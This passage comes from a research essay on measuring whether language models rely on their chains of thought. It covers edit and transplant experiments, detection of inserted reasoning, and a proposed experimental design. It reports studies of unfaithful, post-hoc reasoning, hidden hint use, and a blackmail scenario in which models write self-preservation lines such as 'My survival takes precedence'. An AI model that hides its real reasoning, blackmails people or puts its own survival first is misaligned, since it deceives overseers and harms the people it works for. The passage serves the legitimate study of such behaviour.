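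Resisting inserted reasoning and detecting it also diverged in other tests. On 331 moral judgements and statements about topics such as seeking power, Opus resisted 86.8% of the inserted reasoning, but its balanced detection accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. Some models rarely reported even obvious changes. When the researchers had the inserted text rewritten in pirate dialect, Opus flagged it 93.2% of the time, Qwen3-Coder 0.1% and DeepSeek V3 never.

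The 67.6% may partly reflect formatting. Outside researchers can't write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so they opened a visible thinking block in its reply. Opus mentioned an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging this kind of text, and it was mostly referring to the visible block. The block can't fully account for the flagging, since some of the untampered replies printed in the paper also contain one. Opus's explanations may also not match what led to its verdicts.

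The wording of the question also matters. Letting Opus reason before its verdict raised its balanced accuracy on this kind of text from 72% to 96%. Warning it about inserted text before it answered raised its resistance by 17 to 45 points, depending on where the text appeared. Experimenters measuring detection should ask about inserted text only after the model has answered, because an earlier warning can change the answer.

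### Do models recognise their own chains?

Open-weight models are poor at noticing edits to real chains of thought. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on science, general exam and mathematics questions. They altered half of the chains and warned the models about possible edits. Accuracy was usually a little above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers deleted the second half of a chain or replaced the whole chain with another model's. Without the warning, the models didn't comment on these changes.

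The models detected changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the instructions told the model when another model had written the chain. But it gives no sign that a model is especially good at spotting edits to its own reasoning. These results are consistent with the preference experiment, in which the open-weight models almost never flagged inserted text.

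The models noticed irrelevant sentences more often than other edits. When told that a chain contained an extra sentence, they found an irrelevant one about the Amazon rainforest 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on the general exam questions. They found a paraphrased or deleted step only a few per cent of the time. In a separate test, replacing the rainforest sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step reduced detection below chance.

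Qwen sometimes identified a replaced chain because its option letters didn't match the question's. In multiple-choice experiments, both models should see the options in the same order. Otherwise, a reaction to the mismatched letters could be mistaken for a reaction to the reasoning.

### Reactions that models don't report

A model may react to foreign text without mentioning it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this using entropy, which shows how spread out a model's predictions for the next token are:

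H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy, calculated from the probability of each possible next token, measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. It is close to 0 when the model is almost certain. Researchers had five models from different families answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it processed all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B didn't show this difference, so the effect probably comes from the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

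Whether text is on-policy also depends on what came before it. When asked to describe haggis, an instruction-tuned model began its answer with "Haggis is". The model had higher entropy when the same words began its answer to a request to think of a food than when they followed the original request.

G. and Lindsey also measured how a single unexpected token changes the entropy of the next prediction. If H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change in entropy and S = −ln p is the token's surprisal, which is higher for less likely tokens, then approximately

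ΔH ÷ H = a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

The constant a is positive, so tokens that are more surprising than expected raise entropy. In the assistant's replies, β is negative, so entropy falls when a token is about as surprising as expected. An unlikely edit may therefore make a model's later text more variable, which alone could change its answer. This is another reason to use edits that lead to one specific wrong answer.

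These experiments used ordinary replies from models that aren't specially trained to reason, so the size of the effect in long chains of thought is uncertain. *From Simulation to Enaction* also found that Llama's explicit reports of inserted text relied on a different internal mechanism from its representation of surprise.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models by replacing every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as each model wrote an answer. Average surprisal rose after the replacements in all 19 models, but the models reported the substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. In some replies, they blamed a typo or claimed that the odd word was a joke. At least 62% of each model's replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word, so some of the higher surprisal may come from the disrupted text that followed. Still, experimenters can't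 assume that an edit had no effect just because the model didn't mention it.

### Why no edit is natural to two models

Resampling can make an edit on-policy for one model, but not for two different models at once. If the experimenter samples the wrong step from the writer, the reader might have produced that step much less often, or never. If each model supplies its own wrong step, both edits are on-policy, but the models no longer receive the same text, so a difference in their answers could come from the difference between the edits.

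Choosing a step to which both models assign high probability reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the step still follows a chain that the writer produced and the reader might have begun quite differently. The text would be equally natural to both models only if they assigned the same probabilities at every point, and then there would be no difference between them to test.

With open-weight models, an experimenter can at least measure how unfamiliar an edit is to each one, by averaging the surprisal of its n tokens:

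unfamiliarity = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ ln p(token given the question and all earlier text)

The experimenter can then check whether the sensitivity gap remains among edits that are about equally unfamiliar to both models. Matching edits by probability only partly solves the problem, however. The probability-based sentences in the blackmail experiment had weak effects, which suggests that probability misses part of what makes text fit its context.

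### Reducing the effect of foreign text

Resampled edits fit the chain best, but they take a lot of computation. Macar and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, which used 100 continuations per sentence in its main analysis of importance. Resampling an error can take far more samples than resampling a doubt. If the writer makes a suitable mistake once in 1,000 attempts, the experimenter needs about 1,000 samples for each edit. These mistakes will also be more natural to the writer than to the reader. As a check, the experimenter can sample a second set of errors by having the reader continue the same chain. If the gap is similar for both sets, familiarity with the edit is less likely to explain it.

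Resampling also doesn't stop a model from restoring what the experimenter removed. If the edit replaces "3 × 12 = 36", the model may write 36 again two lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until no sentence with the same meaning appears. The number of rounds measures how persistent the idea is, but each round takes more compute.

Matching the target model's style takes less effort. When Wang and colleagues gave the model writing the inserted text five examples of the target model's normal answers to imitate, detection of inserted reasoning fell from 34% to 6% in Opus 4.5 and from 89% to 4% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Resistance fell by less, as we would expect if it depends mainly on content. In a transplant test, matching the style of the model that wrote the original reasoning may make the edit stand out less to that model but not to the model that receives it. It may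 be better to write one version of the edit in each model's style and give both versions to both models.

The whole chain may be more familiar to a model from the same family as the one that wrote it, and *CoT-X* found that chains transferred better within families. But the benefit isn't reliable. Li and Goyal found that chains from Qwen3-235B helped Qwen3 1.7B no more than chains from other strong models did, even though the smaller model had learned partly from the larger one's output. Models in the same family may also share shortcuts.

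The most practical control is a harmless foreign passage. In the pens chain, the experimenter could have another model write the correct step "Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens" and insert it where the error would go. Then:

effect of the error = answers changed by the foreign error − answers changed by the harmless foreign step

Suppose the error changes 40% of the reader's answers and 30% of the writer's, while the harmless step changes 15% and 5%, respectively. Subtracting the harmless step's effect leaves 25 percentage points for each model, so the error itself affects both equally.

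The harmless step should come from the same source as the error and be just as relevant to the problem. A sentence about the Amazon rainforest would be a poor match for a plausible arithmetic mistake, because models detect the irrelevant sentence much more easily. Even a correct paraphrase can lower accuracy, so it's worth trying several wordings. The subtraction also assumes that a model reacts to foreign text the same way whether or not it contains an error. If unfamiliar phrasing makes a model check steps more carefully, it will catch more errors but still accept the harmless steps. The subtraction will then understate how much the model relies on reasoning in a familiar style.

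## Comparing the writer's sensitivity with the reader's

Once both models have answered from the same edited chains, the experimenter can calculate the gap between them. For one model and one set of chains, let

E = share of the model's answers that change after the edit

N = share of its answers that change between two runs on the unedited chains

Then

sensitivity = E − N

sensitivity gap = writer's sensitivity − reader's sensitivity, on the same edited chains

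A negative gap means that the edits moved the reader more than the writer.

Researchers have used E alone for some time. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) inserted mistakes into chains much as Lanham and colleagues did. The final answer changed on 9.6% of questions with ordinary chains, 28.7% when the model first split the question into smaller ones, and 33.6% when it also answered each of those in a separate context. Changing how the prompt structures a model's reasoning can therefore triple the model's measured sensitivity, so the writer and the reader should produce their chains under the same prompt.

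N is rarely zero. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 2,936 fresh, unedited chains, and 100 of them (3.4%) had the right answer at an early checkpoint but a wrong one at the end.

Some researchers subtract the effect of a paraphrase instead. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) did this for questions that require facts from several documents. Replacing the correct answer in the chain with a wrong one made 57.7% of Qwen3 8B's correct answers wrong, and deleting a step did so for 5.4%. Subtracting the paraphrase effect lowered these figures to 56.9 and 4.6 percentage points. For Qwen3 32B, only 118 of 1,014 questions had a paraphrase that kept all the names and numbers, so the corrected figure covers about 12% of the questions, and those may not be typical.

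### Four patterns

A gap near zero can mean that both models are sensitive or that neither is, so it helps to look at both sensitivities as well as the gap.

| Writer's sensitivity | Reader's sensitivity | How bypass could produce this | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The writer has another route to the answer | The question is easier for the writer; the writer repairs the error; the reader is weaker or follows any text |
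| High | Low | The reader has another route to the answer | The reader discounts foreign text, or the experimenter put the chain in a different place |
| High | High | The writer bypassed the chain while writing it, but follows the text when it gets it back | Both models use the reasoning; both copy a stated answer |
| Low | Low | Both models bypass the chain, perhaps with the same shortcut | The edited step was redundant; both models find the question easy; both repair the error |

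The bypass hypothesis predicts low sensitivity in the writer and high sensitivity in the reader, but silent repair produces much the same pattern. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts a model's responses to an edited step into bypass, self-correction and propagation. In one example, a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, for a total of 8, and the edit changes this to 7 more and a total of 12. If the model continues "So she has 8 apples total", the response counts as bypass, but the model may have compared the 7 with the 3 in the question and used the 3 without comment. Hiding the question, as Phan and colleagues did, shows whether the model can repair the error from the chain alone.

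The reader alone can also produce this pattern. Pairing a steady writer with the most easily misled reader that Aggarwal and colleagues tested would give a large negative gap even if the writer used its chain normally.

When the writer's sensitivity is high and the reader's is low, the writer follows its edited chain and the reader doesn't. A stronger reader may solve the problem itself, and a reader that discounts unfamiliar text will ignore correct and incorrect steps alike. Where the chain is placed also matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same errors either as part of their own output or as text from an outside source. The outside errors triggered 179.5% more correction markers (words such as "But" and "However") on problems based on GSM8K, and 73.6% more on a second mathematics set. If an experimenter puts the chain in the writer's own reasoning but in a user message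 for the reader, the reader will probably correct more errors, which will raise the writer's sensitivity relative to the reader's for a reason unrelated to authorship.

**When both sensitivities are high**, the edited text can evidently change answers, and neither model had a strong alternative when it read the text. Agreement between the models is still weak evidence that they used the reasoning, because if the chain states its answer, both may just be copying it. On the AIME competition problems, Cheng and colleagues looked for points where all four of their readers gave the same answer at two successive cuts. In 91.67% of those cases, the correct answer had already appeared in the chain.

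**Both low.** Long chains contain a lot of text that isn't used to reach the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps depend on each other and found that most errors in DeepSeek-R1's chains for AIME problems weren't used to derive the final answer. The unused share was 89.3% with one annotating model and 89.7% with another. A random edit to such a chain will often land in an attempt that the model later abandons, which should leave both models' answers unchanged. The unused share was low on AIME for gpt-oss and for models without special reasoning training, so random edits may affect answers much less in one writer's chains than in another's. It is better to edit only steps whose results appear in later steps.

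### Swapping the roles

An experimenter can distinguish between some of these explanations by having each model answer from its own chains and the other's. Suppose models A and B each write chains for the same 200 questions, and both answer from both sets. The numbers below are invented.

| Model answering | Chains from | Changed after edit (%) | Changed with no edit (%) | Sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
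| A | A | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| B | A | 46 | 6 | 40 |
| A | B | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| B | B | 40 | 6 | 34 |

On A's chains, the sensitivity gap is 9 − 40 = −31 points. Someone who ran only this half of the experiment might conclude that A had bypassed its reasoning.

On B's chains, A is the reader, and it is still much less sensitive than B. Writer minus reader is now 34 − 8 = +26, so to compare the two halves we need to keep the models in the same order. A minus B is −31 points on A's chains and −26 on B's. Most of the difference is there whichever model wrote the chain. Only the remainder depends on authorship:

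authorship effect = (A − B on A's chains) − (A − B on B's chains) = −31 − (−26) = −5

With 200 questions in each cell, we can't distinguish −5 from zero. If we treat the four cells as independent and each sensitivity s as a simple proportion, the standard error is

√[Σ s(1 − s) ÷ 200] = √[(0.0819 + 0.2400 + 0.0736 + 0.2244) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −16 to +6. The gap on A's chains alone has a standard error of 4.0 points, so it would look very convincing, at −39 to −23, even though most of it has nothing to do with who wrote the text.

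The 5.6 is approximate. Each sensitivity is a difference between two measured rates, and counting the random variation in both raises the standard error to 6.6 points. But the cells share questions and chains, so some of the errors may cancel. A bootstrap deals with both problems by resampling whole questions many times, keeping all the results for each question together, and recalculating the authorship effect each time.

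The same −5 can also be broken down by reader. A is 1 point more sensitive to its own chains than to B's (9 against 8), and B is 6 points less sensitive to its own chains than to A's (34 against 40). So the authorship effect is no evidence that A gives its own reasoning little weight, and if anything the effect comes from B.

We can apply this calculation to the side test described earlier, in which von Recum and colleagues had three models continue their own and each other's edited chains. On chains written by QwQ-32B, QwQ failed to recover on 0.7% of problems and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B failed on 32.9%, a difference of −32.2 points. On chains written by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, QwQ failed on 2.9% and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 34.7%, a difference of −31.8 points. The authorship effect is the first difference minus the second, or −0.4 points. The same calculation gives −1.0 and −1.1 points for the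 other two pairs of models.

These are failures to recover, not net changes in answers. QwQ's score was so close to perfect that its own chains could hardly improve it.

### Why the swap isn't enough

Swapping the roles can lead an experimenter to discard the effect the test was meant to find. Suppose A works out every answer from the question and ignores whatever chain is in its context. It will ignore B's chains as well as its own, so its sensitivity will be low in both halves of the experiment. The calculation above then counts nearly all of A's bypass in the 26 points that don't depend on authorship, which the experimenter may dismiss as a difference between models.

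A small authorship effect therefore rules out that A treats its own edited chains differently from other edited chains, but it doesn't rule out bypass. We need each model's question-only baseline to interpret the shared 26 points.

Suppose A can usually answer 160 of the 200 questions without a chain and usually fails on the other 40. The same invented results on A's chains might then divide as follows.

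| A without a chain | Questions | A's net changes | B's net changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 160 | 2 (1%) | 63 (39%) |
| Usually wrong | 40 | 16 (40%) | 17 (43%) |
| All questions | 200 | 18 (9%) | 80 (40%) |

On questions that A needs a chain to answer, it is about as sensitive to edits as B. Its low overall sensitivity comes from the 160 questions it can answer without one. A could have bypassed its chain on those questions, but we don't know that it did. It may have used the chain when first writing it, and answered without it only when the edited text looked wrong.

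Suppose instead that A usually fails on each of the 200 questions without a chain, but its sensitivity is still 9%. Then A is unlikely to be solving the problems directly from the questions. It must be getting some help from the text, perhaps by using earlier steps to repair the error or by picking up a cue that B misses. This is the more interesting result, and the unedited part of the chain is the place to look for its cause.

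The baseline can be too low because a model that must answer immediately can do less computation before answering than one that first writes 200 tokens, even if those tokens contain nothing useful. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put meaningless filler, such as dots or counting sequences, between the question and the answer. On systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%.

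Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler dots in 2023, and the effect still varies between models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on a spelling task and not at all on addition. A careful experiment therefore includes a second baseline, with filler about as long as the chain. If model A scores 31% with no chain and 61% with dots, up to 30 points of its apparent dependence on the reasoning may come from the extra tokens alone.

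### Reading time and writing time

So far we have described what happens when a model receives a chain and answers from it, but the bypass hypothesis is about what happens when the writer first produces the chain and its answer. We can connect the two because a language model has no memory apart from the text in its context.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. If S₀ is the user's input, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding a token to the end, then each step is

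Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Software usually stores the internal states for earlier tokens in a cache to save time. Levy and colleagues point out that this cache contains nothing the model wouldn't compute again from the tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version. Let hᵢ(s) be the internal state at position i of a text s, at any layer of the model. If a new token w arrives, then

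hᵢ(s ⊕ w) = hᵢ(s) for every position i in s

Later text never alters a model's states for earlier text. If the prompt and tokens are the same up to some point, a writer that receives its own chain rebuilds the states it had when it first reached that point. A different model computes its own states from the same words, and these needn't contain the same information.

The difference matters because internal states can hold results that the text never mentions. In the filler experiments, Brauer and colleagues asked for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. They could decode both numbers from the states at the filler tokens, usually the first number early in the filler and the second later. When the answer was right, they could also decode the sum just before it.

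They then tested whether the answers depended on these states by copying the states at the dots from one run into another. The two runs were on equation problems that shared their arithmetic but had different intermediate values. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% of cases the model gave the answer to the other problem. The dots were identical in both runs, so the change must have come from the copied states.

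In ordinary chains, the writer's internal states may be only slightly ahead of its text. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out its steps for the equation problems, each value appeared in the internal states just before the model wrote it. A writer interrupted mid-chain may therefore have computed only the next result, not the final answer. This finding covers one model and one kind of problem, and a model that has already reached an answer may behave differently.

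The words in a chain of thought can also mean something different to the model that wrote them than to another model. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers but adds 10 to each one when writing it down, so that 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It subtracts 10 from each number when it reads them back. Another program that didn't subtract 10 would get the wrong result. The example doesn't show that real models use such a code, but if one did, its own chains would help it more than they helped other models.

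#### Cutting the chain and inserting an error

These facts mean that truncation and inserted errors measure different things. Suppose the experimenter cuts the pens chain after "3 × 12 = 36". At the cut, the writer is in the same state as when it first wrote that step, including any results it had computed but not written down. If it had already worked out 28 internally, it may be able to answer 14 at once when the reader can't. Truncation is therefore better than inserted errors for finding out what the writer had available at each point. But the writer may just be better at mental arithmetic, so the experimenter still needs to test it on truncated chains that the reader wrote.

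When the chain contains an inserted error, the writer recomputes its original states only up to the edit. From "3 × 12 = 38" onwards, its states differ from those it had while writing the chain. Its answer shows how it responds to a wrong step, which is only indirect evidence of how much it depended on the correct one. A late error leaves most of the writer's original states intact, including any that already hold the correct answer, while an early error changes almost all of them.

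A model could therefore answer correctly when a step is missing but change its answer when the step is wrong, because it uses the step if it is there even though it doesn't need it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) checked for this by taking steps that its truncation test had marked as unnecessary and replacing the text of each with a passage of equal length from another problem, leaving the rest of the chain in place. Across 1,733 chains, the replacement lowered accuracy only on PrOntoQA, a benchmark of logic problems, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points. The two methods agreed on the other benchmarks, but the PrOntoQA result is a good reason to run both.

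Accuracy on cut chains also depends on the chains' quality. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Qwen 2.5 3B answered 24% of questions correctly after four steps of its own chain, but 77% after four steps of a ready-made correct solution. Only about half of the model's own chains led to the right answer, so the gap doesn't show that it benefits more from other people's reasoning. A fair comparison between a writer's chains and a reader's should use only questions on which both chains reach the right answer.

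The experimenter should give the writer back its original tokens, because converting them to text and back can split the words differently. Any edited chain must be run through the model as new text, so that the states after the edit are recomputed too. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that changing one field in a prompt and recomputing only that field's states barely affected the model's decision, because the model had already stored its conclusion in the states of later tokens, such as punctuation and line breaks. The field's own states accounted for less than 1% of the decision. An experimenter who took this shortcut with a chain of thought could easily conclude that the model ignores its reasoning, when leftover states were the reason its answer didn't change.

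### What existing studies supply

Several published studies make part of this comparison, but none appears to make all of it. The full comparison would measure answer changes for the writer and another model on the same edited chains, with repeated unedited runs and a question-only baseline for both.

| Study | Writer gets its own altered chain | Another model gets it | What the study measured | Main gap in the design |
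|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Yes | No | Answer changes | No reader |
| von Recum and colleagues, main test | Yes | No | Recovery | No reader |
| von Recum and colleagues, side test | Yes | Yes | Recovery | No unedited chains or question-only baseline |
| Cui and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Wrong digits adopted | Six word problems, no repeated unedited runs |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | No | Yes | Correct answers lost | No writer |
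| Cheng and colleagues | No | Yes | Accuracy after each cut | No writer |
| Lu and colleagues | No | Yes | Accuracy after each cut | No writer |
| Napa and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whether models noticed the edit | No measure of answer changes |

Napa and colleagues gave each model altered chains from itself and from other models, which is close to the design we need. But a model can miss an edit and still change its answer because of it, so we can't infer from their detection results what the sensitivity gap would have been.

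The degradation measure Lu and colleagues used combines the effect of changing models with the effect of stopping and restarting, because the writer's own run was uninterrupted. Having the writer continue from the same cuts would separate the two effects.

Subtracting one study's reader results from another's writer results can't fill the gaps, because the studies used different questions and edits. Some also let models continue reasoning, while others asked for the answer directly. Completing an existing study would be much easier. Cheng and colleagues have published their code and outputs, so other researchers could give the three writers their own chains, cut at the same ten places.

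### A minimum design

The smallest experiment that could support a conclusion about bypass needs two open-weight models of similar ability, each acting as both writer and reader.

1. Measure both models on every question without a chain, and again with filler of about the same length as a chain. Run each condition several times.

2. Have both models write chains under the same prompt. Keep questions on which both chains end correctly, with a range of baselines, and apply the same selection rule to both models.

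3. Remove the stated answers. For each chain, prepare an unedited version, a version with a harmless foreign step, a version with an error carried forward to a known wrong answer, and a version cut before the edited step. End all the uncut versions at the same place.

4. Give every version to both models, in the place where each model's own reasoning would go. Use the same instructions and the same order of answer options.

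5. Take about eight samples of each, both with an immediate answer and with further reasoning allowed.

6. Calculate the authorship effect separately for questions with low, medium and high baselines, with bootstrap intervals over whole questions.

With sensitivities like those in the invented example, using 2,000 questions in each cell would reduce the standard error of the authorship effect from 5.6 points to about 1.8, enough to detect a 5-point effect about four times in five. With four versions of each chain, two writers, two models answering, eight samples and two answer modes, the experiment would need 512,000 runs, half of which produce only a short answer. This is feasible, since the main test by von Recum and colleagues used more than five times as many runs. An experimenter who only wants to detect large effects can use far fewer questions.

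It also helps to include a writer known to have written its reasoning to fit an answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) trained one by adding the correct answer to the end of each question and asking for plausible reasoning to go with it. With the answer still in its prompt, such a model should have a sensitivity near zero. If the edits often change its answers, low sensitivity is a poor sign of bypass in that setup. The other model's edited chains should change its answers just as rarely, so its authorship effect should also be near zero, even though it doesn't need any of the reasoning it reads.

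The results should include the following for each combination of writer and answering model, with force-answer and free generation kept apart.

| Figure to report | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with no chain and with filler | Shows whether the model could have answered without the reasoning |
| Accuracy with the unedited chain | Shows whether the model can use the chain at all |
| Answers changed on unedited repeats | Gives N, the model's ordinary variation |
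| Answers changed by the harmless foreign step | Estimates the reaction to unfamiliar text |
| Answers changed by the error | Gives E, from which sensitivity follows |
| Answers matching the predicted wrong result | Separates following the error from confusion |
| Visible and silent recoveries | Shows how much of a low sensitivity comes from written corrections |
| Accuracy after the cut | Shows what the model can work out before the edited step |
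| Average surprisal of the edited step | Shows how unfamiliar the edit was to each model |
| Number of questions left after each filter | Shows whether the results cover a typical set of questions |

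## Checking a gap against other evidence

When the reader follows an error that the writer ignores, bypass is only one possible explanation. Experimenters can test more directly for another route to the answer, such as a cue in the prompt or an answer the writer had already reached internally.

### Moving a chain between prompts

If a prompt says that a professor favours option B, a model may answer B whatever its chain contains, and edits to the chain will then have little effect. Using a second model is a poor test of this because the two models also differ in other ways. A cleaner test keeps the same model and changes the prompt.

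Macar and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and exam questions from MMLU, each paired with a hint favouring a wrong option. They ran every question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each of these, they hand-picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed the chain's first sentence after the same question without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

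Transplanting more of the chain made the hinted answer more common. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The new prompt contained no hint, so the extra hinted answers must have come from the transplanted sentences. An unfaithful chain can therefore still influence the model's answer. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

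Any chain that argues for B will probably make B more likely when a model continues from it, even if no hint was involved. Transplanting unhinted chains that also ended in B would control for this and show how much of the effect is specific to the hint. The last few sentences of a chain may also state the answer, so the increase in B's probability from the earlier sentences is more informative.

It also takes a second transplant to measure the direct route, with an ordinary chain placed after the hinted question. Write P(prompt, chain) for the share of hinted answers. Then

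effect through the chain = P(no hint, hinted chain) − P(no hint, ordinary chain)

direct effect = P(hint, ordinary chain) − P(no hint, ordinary chain)

Suppose the model answers B 10% of the time with neither the hint nor the hinted chain, 45% with only the hinted chain, and 15% with only the hint. The hint's effect through the chain is then 35 points, and its direct effect is 5. If these figures were reversed, the hint would affect the answer mostly without going through the chain.

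Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions, where models almost never mention a candidate's gender or ethnicity as a reason. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using CVs that differed only in the name. They then grouped the sentences in its chains by meaning and used a regression to estimate how much of the difference in its decisions between Black women and white men was mediated by those sentences. The average over eight CVs was 77.5%, although only five showed a statistically significant result. This estimate comes from correlations in ordinary chains, so it is weaker evidence than the hint transplant.

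In *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post about this work, Paul B, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that models often leave out hints because mentioning them doesn't help solve the problem. They think the statements a chain does contain generally have a function. A commenter objected that Lanham and colleagues could often cut a chain short without changing the answer, so some of the text may be there only because the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

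One of the researchers agreed that this happens on trivial questions such as 2 + 2, where a long chain may just be a habit from training. But they replied that a chain can be useful even if the answer stays the same. A model might use the chain to check its first guess, and the check might change the answer in only 1% to 10% of similar problems. The commenter accepted this. In a transplant test, a model that uses its chain this way would look insensitive to it on most questions, so it is worth including some on which its first guess is often wrong.

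### When a removed idea comes back

Repeated resampling, described earlier, can rule out that the model restored what the experimenter removed. Macar and colleagues used it in the blackmail scenario, on 20 chains from each of four models. After each round, they searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one. If it was similar enough, they resampled from that point. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its idea survives.

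They then compared the model's final decisions in two sets of runs:

effect = D(decisions when the idea never reappears ‖ decisions when the sentence is present)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of outcomes have the same distribution and increases as their distributions become more different. For a yes-or-no decision, a change in the probability of "yes" from 50% to 53% gives a D of about 0.002.

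Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal, the fewest of any category. Removing them had an effect of only about 0.001 to 0.003, smaller than the effect of removing sentences that planned the blackmail. When the researchers removed a sentence only once and let its idea return, all the categories looked about equally important, so a single edit would not have revealed this difference.

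The method itself accounts for part of the larger effect of planning sentences. If the model never plans blackmail again in a run, it has probably already moved towards a different decision. Selecting those runs therefore mixes the effect of removing the sentence with the effect of whatever else changed the model's decision.

In the pens chain, searching for the number 36 is better than using a measure of similar meaning, which may treat "3 × 12 = 36" and "3 × 12 = 38" as nearly the same sentence. If the writer still answers 14 after 36 no longer appears in the chain, a later copy of the number can't be the reason.

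### Confidence after a corrupted step

A model can become much less certain without changing its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured confidence. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's scores for possible answers with its scores after the clean chain. Let m be the score of the correct answer minus the score of its closest competitor, adjusted for how widely the model's scores vary. Then

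confidence lost = 100 × (m after clean chain − m after corrupted chain) ÷ |m after clean chain|

A value of 100 means the correct answer lost its whole lead. A negative value means the model became more confident after the corruption.

The experiments covered three models on GSM8K, a bracket-matching task and the logic problems in PrOntoQA, with 100 items per task. On GSM8K, the models lost between 61% and 97% of their confidence. The table shows the results for PrOntoQA, including how accurately a simple classifier could read the final answer (true or false) from each model's internal states.

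| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence lost (%) | Classifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100 | 84.3 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 20.6 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | −52.5 | 91.7 |

(The paper's main text swaps the DeepSeek and Llama figures for confidence lost, but its tables agree on the values given here.)

Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already worked out its answer and that the chain interfered with it. This would be bypass, but the corruption also deleted the later steps, so Gemma may instead have become more confident because it had less text to process. A question-only baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

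The classifier was equally accurate for all three models, even though corruption affected their confidence very differently. Therefore, being able to read an answer from a model's internal states doesn't show whether the model relied on its chain to produce that answer.

Ye and colleagues also looked for a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption lowers confidence the most. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and report that later steps contribute little or even do harm. Their table supports this only loosely. The horizon falls at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, 9 to 11 of 12 on bracket matching, and 11 to 16 of 16 on PrOntoQA. Only three of the nine results lie between 70% and 85%, and for two models on PrOntoQA the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to assess.

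The deletion also makes the horizon hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, if corrupting a step lowers confidence only slightly, the model may not use that step, or the steps before it may already be enough.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each step in individual chains. The models typically went from guesses that kept changing to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

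If an experimenter edits the chain after the turning point, the writer may ignore the error even though it needed all the earlier steps. The experimenter should therefore find this point for both models and make at least some edits before it.

### Reading and replacing internal states

If a model has settled on its answer before it writes anything, that is more direct evidence that it didn't get the answer from its chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that a classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal states before the chain began. Shifting those states along the direction the classifier had found could change the answer. When the new answer was wrong, the model sometimes wrote false premises to support it or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises.

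The shift could still have affected the answer through the chain, since it also changed what the model wrote. Transplanting that chain into a run without the shift would test this, as removing the hint from the prompt did.

How early an answer can be read from a model's internal state depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measures how far a model's internal answer is ahead of what its chain reveals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on difficult science questions from GPQA. An early internal signal doesn't mean the model would give that answer if asked. In the arithmetic experiments of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models' direct answers usually became reliably correct only near the end of the chain.

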